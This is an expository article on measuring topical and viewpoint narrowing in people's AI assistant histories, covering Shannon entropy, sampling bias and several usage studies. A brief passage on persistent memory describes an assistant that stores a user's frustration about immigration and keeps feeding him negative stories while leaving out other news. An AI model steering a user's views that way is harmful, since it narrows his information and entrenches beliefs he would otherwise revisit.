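# Benign specialization and harmful narrowing in a person's AI assistant history

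## Why the same fall in topic entropy can be good or bad for the user

Topical narrowing is a fall over time in the range of topics that a person brings to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. It shows up in the person's history, the full chronological record of their conversations. Some people narrow because they have learned what the assistant does well or have settled on what interests them. Others narrow because the assistant or habit has led them to drop views and questions they would have been better off keeping. Researchers often measure the range of topics in a history with a single number, its Shannon entropy, which can fall by the same amount whether the narrowing is healthy or harmful.

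### Two histories with the same numbers

Suppose a programmer starts out using an assistant equally for eight topics: code, recipes, travel, health, money, films, letters and the news. A year later, 70 percent of her conversations are about code, and recipes, travel and letters make up 10 percent each. She tried the assistant on everything and found that it was best at code. She went back to her doctor for health advice and to a friend with good taste for film recommendations. This is task-fit specialization, in which a person's topics narrow because they keep the assistant for tasks it does better than the alternatives.

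A retired teacher also starts with eight equally used topics and ends with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. His largest topic is immigration, which makes him angry. Some months ago he asked whether new arrivals had pushed up rents in his town, and the assistant replied that they probably had, a little. He then asked why the council had let it happen, and after that which councillors had gained from it. He treated each answer as settled when he asked the next question, and he dropped the assistant's "probably" and "a little." He no longer asks whether the rents went up for some other reason.

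To compare the two histories in numbers, an analyst labels each conversation with a topic, meaning its main subject, and works out what share of the conversations falls under each label. The formula that turns these shares into one figure comes from telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a choice is when one knows only the probabilities. He asked that it change smoothly with the probabilities, that it grow with the number of equally likely options, and that it add up properly when one splits a choice into two successive choices. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three demands:

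H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of one topic and the sum runs over all topics. H is then the topic entropy of the history, in bits. At the start each of the eight topics has a share of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so each topic contributes 0.375 and the total is 3 bits. A year later, for the programmer and the teacher alike:

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − 3 × (0.1 × log₂ 0.1)

H = (0.7 × 0.515) + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322)

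H = 0.360 + 0.997 ≈ 1.36 bits

Jost's *Entropy and diversity*, which deals with species in ecology rather than topics, explains entropy as the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a sampled item. Eight equal topics take three questions, each of which halves the remaining options. With the later shares, the first question would be "is it the main topic?", and that question would be enough 70 percent of the time. Asking about one topic after another takes 1.5 questions on average, and asking questions that cover several conversations at once brings the average closer to 1.36.

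Entropy in bits is awkward for comparing ranges of topics. Jost points out that most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as one of eight, yet their entropies are 4 and 3 bits. The effective number of topics, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, solves this problem. It is the number of equally used topics that would give the same entropy. Both invented people go from 2³ = 8 effective topics to about 2.6, a fall of 68 percent, while their raw entropy fell by 55 percent. A report of how much someone narrowed therefore has to state which measure it uses.

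The entropy calculation does not depend on which topic holds the 70 percent. Shannon notes that shuffling the probabilities among the outcomes leaves H the same, and he set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". That was sensible for a telephone line, but it leaves out most of the facts needed to judge what has happened to the teacher. Histories with different proportions can also have the same entropy. One with three topics at 54, 35 and 11 percent comes to 1.36 bits as well. Jost describes a diversity index as sorting communities into equivalence classes, whose members the index treats as equally diverse. The programmer and the teacher share one class before the change and another after it.

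Topic entropy also ignores the order of conversations. If the teacher's conversations were shuffled at random, the entropy would stay the same, even though the questions would no longer build on the previous answers. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used entropy to measure the mix of purposes in users' messages to a chatbot, but they had to add separate measures for the sequence, such as the probability that two consecutive exchanges keep the same purpose.

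### Viewpoints, memory and lock-in

The teacher's dropping recipes is less worrying than what happened within the one topic he kept. Viewpoint narrowing is a fall over time in the range of positions a person meets or considers within a topic. Research on news recommendation has long had to distinguish the range of viewpoints from the range of topics. In *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, Mulder, Inel and colleagues contrast topic diversity, where a system mixes stories about the coronavirus with stories about a farmers' strike, with a system that offers different opinions on the coronavirus measures.

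Entropy can also describe viewpoints, if someone labels them. *Events and Controversies*, a 2014 study of web browsing around a shocking news event, applied Shannon's formula to the kinds of page each person visited about American gun policy. It contrasts a reader of three sites that all support gun control with a reader of one site for gun control, one for gun rights and one balanced site. The entropy of the viewpoint labels is 0 bits for the first reader and about 1.58 bits for the second. Both have a topic entropy of zero because they read about a single topic.

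Shannon's rule for joint events connects the two measures. The joint entropy of topic and position equals the topic entropy plus the average entropy of positions within each topic, weighted by the topic's share. If half of the teacher's immigration conversations explored the case for tighter limits, half explored the case against, and his other topics involved no positions, the positions would add 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 bits to the topic entropy of 1.36 bits, for a total of 2.06. If every immigration conversation argued the same side, the positions would add nothing and the total would stay at 1.36. A person's viewpoints can therefore collapse even when the topics don't narrow, and someone who discusses fewer topics can still hear every side of those that remain.

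The shares also leave out persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks this process into steps. The system builds a store of information from the history, retrieves the items that seem relevant to a new question, and places them beside the question before the model answers. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers.

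Such memory has grown from saved notes into something closer to a running profile of the user. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with notes that usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can review a summary, correct it or turn memory off. They can also see some of the sources behind an answer, though the list may omit factors that shaped the answer.

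Memory is mostly a convenience for the programmer, who doesn't have to explain her project again every morning, but it might be part of the problem for the teacher. Tan and colleagues illustrate the risk with someone who has voiced frustration about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that has stored the frustration may keep suggesting negative stories about foreigners and leave out other local news. The example doesn't establish that memory narrowed any particular person's history, but it does show one way an assistant could have contributed to the teacher's, which nobody could detect from his topic shares.

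The outcome people fear most here is lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent, and in its formal model defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The paper is mainly about whole populations, and it treats a loss of diversity across the group as the observable sign of lock-in. For one person, a weaker definition is more useful, in which lock-in means that the person's views or interests have become hard to change even when good reasons to change them appear.

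On this definition, lock-in depends on how someone would respond to a good reason to change, so a history that contains no such reason is poor evidence for or against it. The teacher may be locked in, or he may never have seen the figures on housebuilding in his town. If the assistant became very good at questions about money and the programmer heard so from people she trusts, but she never tried asking it about money again, her settled habit would start to look like lock-in too.

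### Range, cause and harm

Asking whether a user is narrowing combines three questions: whether the range of topics fell, what caused the fall, and whether the person is worse off.

Topic entropy measures the range of a person's topics fairly well, given enough conversations and sensible labels. By this measure, the programmer's and the teacher's ranges narrowed by the same amount.

Identifying the cause requires a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of how the person's use or views would have developed without the influence being tested. Suppose the teacher's town held a bitter vote that year on housing for asylum seekers. He might have asked about immigration just as often with an assistant that remembered nothing and never agreed with him. His topic shares would be the same whether the vote, the assistant's memory or his own temperament caused the change.

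Harmful narrowing is narrowing that leaves the person worse off by a stated standard, and people disagree about which standard to use. Knowing whether the user or the assistant caused the narrowing doesn't settle whether it is harmful. An assistant might steer a lonely person towards birdwatching, which then crowds out everything else in the history and makes the person happier. The programmer chose freely to stop asking about health, but she is worse off if she has no doctor after all and the assistant would have told her to have a mole looked at.

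Li and colleagues offer some experimental evidence that the range of a person's uses can change separately from how useful the assistant is to them. They randomly gave 9,586 new users of a chatbot called Agnes either a warm, engaging persona or a neutral one, both running on the same model. Among people who opened with social chat, the warm persona raised the entropy of their purposes in the first session by 9.2 percent, with no significant increase in the files they produced. Among people who opened with a request for knowledge, it raised the number of files by 18.7 percent, and entropy did not change significantly. Using entropy as a proxy for output in this experiment would therefore have picked out the wrong group. However, the entropy here covers three broad purposes (doing tasks, socializing and seeking knowledge), which are much coarser than topics, and the number of files is only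 a rough measure of benefit.

Researchers studying real histories also interpret changes in range differently. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analyzed the histories of 300 people and found that the Shannon diversity of their topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by the middle of 2025. They take the wider range as a possible sign of growing trust and dependence, and describe someone who relies on ChatGPT only for programming as using a specialized tool. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the number of distinct purposes and subject areas in their conversations fell by roughly 10 to 30 percent. They describe this as a shift from exploring uses to exploiting familiar ones, and worry that people with fixed habits may never discover more useful tasks. Both readings are reasonable, and both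 depend on a view of what is good for users, which can't be derived from a measure of diversity.

In the two invented histories, topic entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.36 bits for both the programmer and the teacher, so any rule that uses only topic entropy must classify them the same way. If only one of them is worse off, the rule is wrong about one of them. A steep fall might still work as a statistical warning sign if most people with such a fall were worse off, but finding that out would first require measuring harm by other means.

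Misreading either history can harm the user. If a company reads the teacher's history as specialization, the assistant will keep building on his last conclusion. If that ends in lock-in, he will be harder to correct, because good reasons that arrive later will move him less. A company that reads the programmer's history as harmful might turn off the memory that holds her project details, or suggest unrelated subjects during her debugging sessions. Hicke and Tomlinson recommend helping users break out of their habits, which makes sense for people who never found out what else the assistant could do, but the programmer had already tried eight uses and kept the ones that worked.

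## What topic entropy measures and whether users' histories narrow

Hicke and Tomlinson found narrowing among new Bing Copilot users, while Karnam and colleagues found broadening among longtime ChatGPT users. The two groups differ in many ways, but some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Topic entropy and simple topic counts can both change a lot even when a person's interests don't.

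### How the number moves when interests don't

How finely an analyst divides the topics can determine whether entropy falls or rises. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lists debugging, environment setup, documentation, planning, repository management, data analysis and research as separate tasks. Suppose an analyst splits the programmer's code topic into these seven, and her later coding conversations are spread equally among them. Her later history then has ten topics at 10 percent each, with an entropy of 3.32 bits. If all her coding conversations a year earlier were about debugging, her starting entropy is still 3 bits. Her effective topics therefore rise from 8 to 10, whereas they fell from 8 to 2.6 when code was a single topic.

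Splitting a topic with share p into m equal parts adds p × log₂ m bits of entropy. Finer labels therefore add the most entropy to a history with one dominant topic, which is also the kind that looks narrowest under coarse labels. Published studies differ widely in how finely they divide messages. Li and colleagues used three purposes, which limits entropy to 1.58 bits. Hicke and Tomlinson used nine purposes and thirty subject areas, and Karnam and colleagues used forty topics, which allows up to 5.32 bits.

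No single number of topics suits everyone. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) describes topic models of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. The number of topics that best described a person's questions ranged from 5 to 25. One user had four main clusters and another had more than twenty. A fixed list of eight labels would hide most changes in the second user's history, but a separate list for each person would make their entropies hard to compare.

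Most studies use a language model to label topics, and it makes mistakes. Karnam and colleagues checked the topic labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o against human judgments on 50 conversations and found 70 percent of them correct. If a labeler with that accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the other seven of eight topics, a person who only talks about code would appear to have 1.72 bits of topic entropy, or 3.3 effective topics, instead of 0 bits and one topic. The programmer's fall from 8 effective topics to 2.6 would look like a fall from 8 to 5. Real mistakes are probably less even, since a labeler is more likely to confuse health with mental health than with travel. Consistent mistakes, such as filing every question about rent under politics, can lower the entropy instead.

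Replacing the labeler is risky too. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had three language models classify the same personal questions by the role the user was giving the AI. Agreement between the models was 0.62 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company that switched from one of these models to another halfway through a history could easily record a change that the user never made.

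The length and dates of the time window also affect the entropy. Someone who spends each of eight months on a different topic has an entropy of 0 bits in every month and 3 bits over all eight. More generally, the entropy of a combined period is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, weighted by number of conversations. An analyst who compares a person's first month with the following year will therefore tend to find broadening.

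The topics people ask about also vary with the season and the day of the week. Anthropic found in data from spring 2026 that personal conversations made up around 35 percent of Claude use on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. On April 14, the day before the American tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A fall in entropy between March and April might only mean that someone was doing their taxes, so comparing the same months in different years is safer.

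People also move tasks from one product to another. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks on its chat website, Claude.ai, had fallen from 24 percent of conversations to 19 percent in three months. One reason was that coding was moving to Claude Code, an agent whose traffic the company counts separately. If the programmer made the same move, her chat history would contain only recipes, travel and letters in equal shares. Its entropy would rise from 1.36 bits to 1.58, even though she was writing as much code with AI as before. The teacher's history might have narrowed because he now asks a different assistant for recipes.

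Researchers who see only one company's logs can hardly detect such divided use. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a four-day diary study of ten people who used several AI models, describes how they arranged those models in hierarchies. The participants were mostly in their twenties and good with technology, so they may have switched between models more deliberately than most people do. Four days is also too short to tell whether a hierarchy lasts. Still, the diaries show why a topic's disappearance from one history is weak evidence that the person has stopped asking about it.

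### Why chatting less looks like narrowing

Even with perfect labels and a single product, entropy measured from a short history tends to be too low. Suppose the programmer still divided her conversations equally among eight topics, but had only 20 conversations in a month. Each topic would come up 2.5 times on average, but by chance some might come up five times and others not at all. The observed shares would then be less equal than her real ones, which lowers the entropy.

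The average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of topics the person uses and N is the number of conversations. A nat is the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms, and it equals about 1.44 bits. To see where the formula comes from, write p for a topic's true share and q for its observed share. For small errors:

observed entropy − true entropy ≈ −Σ (q − p)(ln p + 1) − Σ (q − p)² / (2p)

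The first sum is zero on average, because the observed shares equal the true shares on average. The second sum always lowers the result. If the conversations are independent, the average of (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each topic lowers the measured entropy by an average of (1 − p)/(2N). The shares add up to 1, so adding (1 − p) over all K topics gives K − 1, and the total average reduction is (K − 1)/(2N). This total doesn't depend on the shares, so the same formula applies to specialists and generalists.

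With 8 topics and 20 conversations, the shortfall is 7/40 = 0.175 nats, or about 0.25 bits. With 200 conversations, it is about 0.025 bits. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for eight equally common topics gives 0.28 bits at 20 conversations. The programmer's measured entropy would then average 2.72 bits, or 6.6 effective topics. If she had 200 conversations one month and 20 the next, her measured number of effective topics would drop from about 7.9 to 6.6 without any change in her interests.

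Chance also makes individual results vary around that average. With the programmer's later shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, a sample of 20 conversations is typically off by about 0.29 bits in either direction, and a sample of 200 by about 0.09. The error is larger for real conversations because they come in runs. A person planning a trip may have ten conversations about it in a week, which provide much less information about the person's usual interests than ten unrelated conversations would.

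The simplest correction, called the Miller–Madow correction, adds the estimated shortfall back, using the number of topics that appeared in place of K. For eight equally common topics and 20 conversations, it raises the average result from 2.72 bits to 2.95, close to the true value of 3. It works less well for people with many rare topics, most of which won't appear in a small sample. Another method, the jackknife, recalculates the entropy with each conversation left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias.

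When comparing two periods, it is often easier to make the samples equal. If someone had 200 conversations in the spring and 20 in the autumn, an analyst can draw 20 of the spring conversations at random, calculate their entropy, repeat this a thousand times, and compare the average with the autumn figure. Both figures will still be somewhat too low, but the difference in volume will no longer produce a drop in entropy by itself. This method wastes data, and it can't detect a topic that the person cares about but never raised during the period.

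Counting distinct topics has the same problem. A person who drew equally on thirty subject areas would touch 14.8 of them on average in 20 conversations and 12.0 in 15, a fall of 19 percent. Very small samples also limit how high entropy can be. Anthropic's spring study linked a survey to people's use of Claude and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise. That is a reasonable minimum for averages over about 9,700 people, but the entropy of five conversations can't exceed 2.32 bits, however wide the person's interests are.

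In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the warm persona raised the entropy of users' purposes by 5.8 percent and the number of exchanges by 24.2 percent over the whole study. Part of the rise in entropy may again come from session length, because a longer session gives a second or third purpose more chances to appear.

### Newcomers who settle down

Hicke and Tomlinson tried to follow people from their first conversation. They took Bing Copilot logs from January to September 2024 and excluded anyone who appeared in the first three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to fifty or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A language model labeled each conversation with a purpose, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and a subject area, such as law and politics.

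The researchers divided each person's active days into four equal parts and counted the different purposes and subject areas in each. The counts fell by 10 to 30 percent from the first part to the last, and the drop was statistically significant whether people were active on up to 10 days, 11 to 25 days, or more than 25.

Their counts have the weakness that the thirty-subject example illustrates. Quarters with equal numbers of active days can contain different numbers of conversations, and the paper reports no adjustment for this. For someone active on only four days, each quarter is a single day, and the first may well be busy because people are trying things out with a new assistant. The shares of the different subject areas changed little over users' histories, which is consistent with newcomers dropping a few one-off experiments and otherwise carrying on much as they began.

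Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. People could use the models for free through the website Hugging Face if they agreed to share their data. The result changed direction in this dataset. People with low and moderate activity explored more purposes and subjects over time, and the most active people showed no significant change.

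The WildChat result deserves less weight because the collection has no user accounts, so researchers treat each scrambled internet address as a person. Someone who changes networks is counted as a new user, and a family or office that shares an address is counted as a single user. If more people in an office start using the service, the records may look like one person whose interests are broadening. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations, but they accept that some mix-ups remain.

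WildChat's users are also unusual. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations on WildChat and 5.1 percent on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Karnam and colleagues note that nearly 95 percent of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Of 2.6 million users, only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Contributors knew that others would see their chats, which may have kept them from discussing private subjects.

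Some of the users in WildChat are programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39 percent of the conversations started with a long block of text that also opened at least 99 others, which suggests that a program sent them. One such template, for a chatbot persona in a gaming group, accounts for about 200,000 conversations. A script that sends the same request all day would look like an extremely specialized user. Most of the largest templates appeared after August 2024, so the researchers ended their main analysis at that point. Removing the remaining templated conversations did not significantly change the trends.

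Other work on WildChat suggests that how a person words requests stabilizes much faster than what they ask for. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated the content of each request from the words around it. For example, "Could you please write a poem about rain?" contains a request for a poem and a polite formula that would work for almost any request. Among 2,092 long-term users, each new phrasing increasingly resembled the person's recent ones.

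To check that this wasn't a side effect of having more conversations, the researchers shuffled the order of each person's requests 50 times and measured again. The strong convergence disappeared. Topic entropy ignores order, so it would not have detected this pattern.

A second paper, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), counted how many types of request and phrasing people had used after each session. A request or phrasing counted as a new type if its wording was far enough, by a computer measure of similarity in meaning, from everything the person had tried before. For 2,032 long-term users, the number of request types after i sessions was close to 0.645i + 0.898, a steady rate of about two new types every three sessions. The number of phrasing types leveled off at between two and four within about five sessions.

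A user's topics could still narrow despite this steady growth. A request for a Python script and one for a database query might count as two types but both belong to the topic of code. Zhu and colleagues also found that consecutive requests became more alike over time, even as new types kept appearing. Both findings would be true of someone working through a long series of new but related problems.

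People's phrasing can also become more varied again after it has settled. The researchers looked at 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available. Their last few phrasings with the old model were nearly identical to each other, but their first ones with the new model differed from those about as much as a beginner's early attempts differ from each other. These people chose to switch, so they may have been more curious than average, and the comparison covers their phrasing, not their topics.

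### Long-standing users who spread out

Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 established ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their histories contained 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. GPT-4o described the main topic of each conversation in a few words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions first into 99 clusters and then into 40 topics.

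Topic diversity rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, but the paper gives no unit. If the values are in nats, the number of effective topics rose from 2.7 to 5.5, and if they are in bits, it rose from 2 to 3.2. Diversity rose fastest after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Programming's share of conversations was 52 percent smaller on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, and mathematics' share was 36 percent smaller, while the share for health was 33 percent larger and the share for roleplay was 186 percent larger.

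Some of this rise could come from people chatting more. The participants averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or about 20 a month, a sample easily small enough to distort entropy. *LLMs as Oracles* analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 ChatGPT and Claude users sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and found that the number of messages per person doubled each year.

Suppose a typical participant in the ChatGPT study used twelve topics and went from 14 conversations a month to 28. If the researchers calculated diversity month by month, as they did for the roles people gave ChatGPT, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.2 nats even if the participant's interests stayed the same. The reported rise is 0.7, so if that figure is in nats, the extra conversations would explain a little over a quarter of it. Karnam and colleagues don't report correcting for the number of conversations, but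 a correction of this size would leave most of the broadening.

A changing group of participants is another possible cause. Someone who joined ChatGPT in early 2025 isn't in the 2024 average, so if later joiners had wider interests, the average would rise even though no individual changed. *LLMs as Oracles* dealt with this problem by comparing each person's later messages only with that person's earlier ones. It measured how often people asked the AI to settle a personal question, such as whether a friend was upset, rather than help them think it through. Among personal questions, the odds of asking for a verdict rose by 40 percent a year within the same person. This result doesn't directly show whether people covered more or fewer topics, but the same comparison would make the evidence on topic diversity much stronger.

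Both groups of donors also kept using an assistant. The 300 ChatGPT users had to meet a minimum level of use, and only 52 of the 932 people who started the survey for *LLMs as Oracles* qualified and finished the study. People who narrowed to one topic, lost interest and stopped using the assistant are unlikely to appear in either group.

Zhu and colleagues found that users who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions kept using the service for longer. This could make the selection stronger, because people with long histories may have been unusually exploratory from the start.

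Anthropic's March 2026 report has the same difficulty. It used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7 percent of use in the older group and 22.2 percent in the newer one. This small difference suggests broader use among experienced people.

However, this comparison does not track the same people over time. Anthropic points out that early adopters may always have been different, for example because more of them were programmers. It also notes that the older group includes only people who signed up a year earlier and stayed. The newer group still includes many who will soon give up. If people with narrow or disappointing uses are more likely to leave, the older group would look broader even if each person's interests stayed the same.

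### Why the results differ, and what averages hide

The Copilot and ChatGPT studies begin at different points in people's use. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at the first weeks and months, when a newcomer may try an assistant on many things and then drop some of them. Karnam and colleagues looked later, at people who had found the assistant useful enough to keep using for months or years. The studies could both be right, since a person could easily narrow in the first month and broaden over the next two years.

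The products also differed. Bing Copilot was attached to a search engine, and in April 2024 about 62 percent of its conversations were simple factual lookups. ChatGPT in 2025 had voice, images and a stronger model, and people could reasonably bring it tasks it would have handled badly two years earlier. The Copilot study ended in September 2024, before most of the broadening in the ChatGPT data.

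The choice between counts and entropy might also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a person's conversations are split 70, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent among five topics, and a year later they are split equally among four. The count has fallen by 20 percent, but entropy has risen from 1.46 to 2 bits, and the effective number of topics from 2.7 to 4. Dropping rare topics lowers the count much more than entropy. If Copilot's newcomers mostly gave up things they had tried once, their topic entropy may have fallen by less than 10 to 30 percent, or even risen.

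*The Shift to Agentic AI* makes a similar distinction for groups of users, between the share of people who ever use a category and the share of work that falls into it. Many people may use a category once while most of their messages fall into a few others. For a single history, reporting both the number of topics and the effective number of topics would show whether someone had dropped rare topics or come to rely more on the main one.

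Trends across a whole user base may not reflect changes in individual users. In the Copilot data, factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations in six months, while text generation rose from 6 to 12 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals had changed very little. Most of the shift came from new users, who had different habits.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about individuals from several recent reports. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, shows that writing and technical help dominated non-work use early on, and that practical guidance and information seeking grew later. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) interprets a rise in conversational and personal topics in WildChat as a broadening of use. Either trend could appear without any individual's use becoming broader. A user base can also become more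 varied while many of the people in it become more repetitive. OpenAI (2026) reports that a broader mix of people used ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, and that they used it for increasingly recurring tasks.

If eight people talk to an assistant equally often, each about only one topic, and no two share a topic, each person's conversations have a topic entropy of 0 bits, but their combined conversations have an entropy of 3 bits. Anthropic's figures for the ten most common tasks also combine many users, so they can't distinguish a group of generalists from a group of specialists with different specialties.

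Averaging people's individual changes solves that problem but can hide differences between people. If half the users go from eight effective topics to four and the other half go from four to eight, the average stays at six, and a test of the average change will find nothing. An average fall of 20 percent could mean that everyone narrowed by a fifth, or that 40 percent of people narrowed by half and the rest stayed the same. These cases would call for very different responses. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that people in their data may have moved in different directions without the averages showing it.

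A study could look for such people by calculating the change in each history separately, with equal numbers of conversations in the early and late periods. To estimate how much change to expect from chance, it could shuffle the dates within each history many times and recalculate the difference between "early" and "late" each time. If the real changes are more spread out than the shuffled ones, some people's topics have shifted, even if the average change is zero. Shuffling whole weeks at a time would keep most runs of related conversations together, and breaking up those runs would make chance differences look too small.

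Detecting a fall in one person's topic entropy requires a long history. For someone with the programmer's later shares, two samples of 20 conversations typically differ in entropy by about 0.4 bits through chance alone. A 30 percent fall from 1.36 bits, the top of the range that Hicke and Tomlinson found for counts, would be about the same size. With 200 conversations in each period, the typical chance difference is about 0.13 bits, so a 0.4-bit fall would be much easier to tell from noise.

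## How task fit, skill and stable interests narrow a history

When a history is long enough to show a real fall in topic entropy, the simplest explanation is that the person has learned what the assistant is good for. People also ask different questions about a subject as they become more skilled in it, and some people had few interests to begin with. None of this has to leave anyone worse off, though it sometimes does, even when the assistant has done nothing wrong.

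### Keeping the assistant for what it does best

Suppose a parish clerk has ten kinds of task that come up equally often: letters, spreadsheets, translations, train times, recipes, legal questions, birdsong, presents, local news and crosswords. In January she has ten conversations with an assistant about each, and every time she compares the result with what she would otherwise have used. The assistant writes better letters than she does, repairs her spreadsheets and translates well. But the railway's website is more reliable for train times, her solicitor is better placed to answer legal questions because he has read the lease, and she prefers to do the crossword unaided. By June she uses the assistant only for letters, spreadsheets and translations.

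Her topic entropy has fallen from log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and her effective number of topics from ten to three. But she still does the same things, such as cooking and taking trains, as often as before. A record of her tasks, rather than her conversations, would have an entropy of 3.32 bits in both months.

This process should show up in the number of conversations. Her total falls from 100 a month to 30, while each topic she keeps stays at ten. If letters had crowded out her other interests, there would be more conversations about letters. This difference is hard to see in the shares, because letters rise from 10 to 33 percent of the history although she writes no more of them. The timing of the fall in entropy can also mislead. If she drops one topic at a time, the first lowers the entropy by 0.15 bits and the last, which takes her from four topics to three, lowers it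 by 0.42. The fall therefore seems to speed up before it stops, even if she gives up topics at a steady pace.

Information systems researchers use the term task-technology fit for the match between what a tool can do and what a task requires. Fit narrows a history only if the assistant is better than the alternatives at some tasks and not at others. If it were better at all ten of the clerk's tasks, the clerk would keep using it for all ten. An improved assistant can therefore broaden the history of someone who had sensibly narrowed their use of it.

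Assistants seem to serve some tasks better than others. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model judge whether each WildChat conversation completed the user's task. Among people active on ten days or fewer, it judged 94 percent of text-generation requests complete, but only 62 percent of attempts to find a website. In the Copilot data, the more active users gradually devoted a smaller share of their use to finding websites, as we would expect if task fit shaped what they used the assistant for. The completion judgments are shaky, since two human annotators agreed on only 62 percent of a sample. The conversations also date from before September 2024, when assistants could do much less.

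Anthropic found in February 2026 that paying users of Claude chose Opus, its most capable class of model, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Across occupations, the share of tasks done with Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that workers earn for the task. Programmers may use Opus more than students do because they have noticed that it writes better code, but students may also be more careful about usage limits.

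The best model for a task also differs between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* compared each user's ranking of models with the ranking for all users combined. The average correlation was 0.43 with one scoring method and 0.04 with another, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Many users had voted only a few dozen times on up to twenty models, so chance must account for some of the disagreement.

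### When to stop trying new things

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, calls the search for new possibilities "exploration" and the use of what one already knows "exploitation". He writes mainly about organizations, but he notes that individuals also have to trade one off against the other. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each coin buys a chance of winning and some information about that machine. A player who keeps switching wastes coins on poor machines, but one who settles quickly may never find the best machine.

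How much a person should explore depends on how long they will be able to use what they learn. Suppose the clerk needs ten minutes to test the assistant on a new task, and the test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a method that saves her two minutes a week. The expected saving is 0.4 minutes a week, so it takes 25 weeks to recover the ten minutes. The test is worth doing if she has years of work ahead of her, but not if she will retire in a few months. People also tend to try the most promising tests first, so later ones offer less. A sensible person will therefore explore widely at first and less over time, and their topic entropy will fall.

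But it shouldn't fall all the way. March points out that new alternatives may appear and the returns from old ones may change. Both happen with AI assistants, whose makers release new models several times a year. Suppose the clerk still has ten conversations a month about each of her three main topics, but also tries each of the other seven once a month. Her entropy is then 2.52 bits instead of 1.58, and her effective number of topics is 5.7 instead of three. Seven short conversations a month nearly double her measured range, although the assistant is useful to her for the same three tasks.

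March also explains why people and organizations tend to explore too little. The benefits of exploitation are quick and clear, while those of exploration are uncertain and often arrive much later. In theories of limited rationality, people mostly search when their best option falls short of some target. If the clerk's target is a letter that nobody complains about, she has no reason to look for anything better once an assistant meets it.

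### Getting better at a subject

In her first month, the programmer might ask what an error message means, how to sort a list and which language to learn. A year later she asks why a database locks up only when two particular jobs run on the same night. She no longer needs help with the basics, so she stops asking about them, and her new questions are harder and more specific.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, offer an economic account of how skill can concentrate a person's activities. Their example is music. They treat the appreciation that a listener gets at time j as something the listener produces:

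M(j) = f(t(j), S(j))

S(j) = h(M(j−1), M(j−2), …, E(j))

Here M is appreciation of music, t is time spent on music, S is skill at appreciating it, and E is education and similar influences. Economists call S consumption capital. Past listening raises S, and a higher S makes each further hour more rewarding. A given amount of appreciation therefore takes less time as the person gains experience, and they consume more of it relative to other things.

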